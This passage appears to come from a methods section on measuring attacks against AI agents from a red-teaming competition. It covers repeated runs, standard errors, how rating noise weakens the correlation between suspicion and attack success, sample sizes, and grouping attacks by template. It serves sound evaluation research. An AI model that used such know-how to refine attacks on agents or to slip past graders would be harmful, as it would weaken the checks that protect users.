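Each attack should run many times on each of several models. One run is not enough, since many of the competition's successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a success rate measured over ten runs still has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A program should check what the agent did, and anyone who grades what the program can't check should not see the attack.

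Noise in the ratings or the outcomes weakens the measured correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

Reliability is the share of the variation between items that is not noise. Suppose the true correlation is −0.44, and reliability is 0.8 for the averaged suspicion ratings and 0.55 for the outcome labels. The second figure is about the level of agreement among Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers. Noise would then shrink the measured correlation to −0.29.

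Researchers would also need about 200 independent attacks to have an 80% chance of detecting a measured correlation of −0.2, and about 780 for −0.1. To test whether suspicion predicts success within each type of attack, they would need that many of each type. Near-copies don't count as independent. In the large competition, four of the five most widely effective templates each came from a single person, so the analysis should group attacks by author and template.

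Repeating the ratings and tests in later rounds of a competition would show whether a correlation found on one generation of models holds for the next.
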